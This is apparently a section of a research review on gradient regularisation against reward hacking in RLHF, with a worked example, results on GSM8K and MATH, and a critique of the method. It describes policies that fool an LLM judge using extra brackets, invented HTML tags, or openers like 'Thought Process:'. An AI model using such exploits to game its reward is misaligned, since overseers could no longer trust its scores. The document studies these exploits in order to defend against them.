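### Penalising steep gradients

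*Gradient regularisation* is the most direct attempt to connect the training dynamics with reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. They therefore maximise

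$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on its gradient.

Suppose two peaks are equally high and the reward falls by $\tfrac12kd^2$ at distance $d$ from the top. At $d=0.1$, the reward on a sharp peak with $k=100$ is 0.5 below the top and the slope is 10, while on a broad peak with $k=1$ the reward is 0.005 below the top and the slope is 0.1. The penalty is 10,000 times as large on the sharp peak. The slope and the penalty are both zero at the top of either peak, so the method works only while the policy is approaching the top or noisy updates keep it slightly off the top.

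The next step in the argument is that if the policy's weights sit on a broad peak, similar answers should receive similar proxy rewards. If similar answers also have similar true quality, large differences in proxy reward between them must be errors, so a broad peak should contain fewer such errors. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, and in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

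The software estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, shifting the weights slightly along it, and computing the gradient again on the same answers. This adds little time. In one setup, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using either a rule-based checker or a small language model as the judge. The language model judge was given the correct answer, but the policy still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy after training.

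| Penalty | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty added 3 to 4 points with the checker and 20 to 66 points with the judge. Most of its benefit therefore depends on the reward being exploitable. Even with the penalty, the policies trained with the judge finished 8 to 15 points below those trained with the checker.

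Training was also steadier with the checker, which suggests that it helped the optimiser somewhat. Ackermann and colleagues describe this partly as preventing another kind of hacking, in which the policy concentrates on the easier reward for correct formatting. They also apply the term to a run on the MATH dataset with no penalty. After step 250 of that run, accuracy rose slightly on the easiest questions but fell on the harder ones. If their five difficulty groups are equally large, average test accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. Overfitting or a loss of useful variety seems a better description than hacking, because a policy that gets fewer test questions right isn't exploiting the checker on them.

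Resetting the reference model is a second link between stability and reward hacking. NVIDIA's researchers used resets to recover long runs with checkable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues tried them in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, but did not improve one of the four models.

A weaker KL penalty can't fully explain this gain. Each round of training multiplies the best policy's probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, so four rounds with $\beta=0.2$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta=0.05$. Yet no fixed coefficient matched the resets, so the path training took also mattered. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped as the reward rose, then fell along with the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error.

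These results are the best evidence for a shared cause, but the gradient norm is an ambiguous signal. In the judge experiment it rose as hacking began, which Ackermann and colleagues take as support for their theory. It should also rise whenever a policy changes its behaviour quickly. If a policy uses an exploit with probability $p$ and the exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward, the gradient on each of the two logits has size $p(1-p)\Delta$. This grows from $0.001\Delta$ at $p=0.1\%$ to $0.25\Delta$ at 50%, then shrinks as the exploit takes over. The gradient would follow the same curve if the policy were learning a rare but correct method.

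For the same reason, a gradient penalty might favour policies that have settled on one answer, since their gradients are small. We can't tell from the accuracy and reward results whether that happened, but we could if entropy were measured too. If the penalty reduced hacking while entropy fell as fast as before, the shared cause could not include entropy collapse.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a broad peak where the proxy is wrong, but say they know of no reward with such a peak. The judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* may be an example. It accepted "Thought Process:" and several similar openers as complete answers, so small changes to the exploit didn't lose the reward. Training against that judge with a gradient penalty would be a hard test of the theory.
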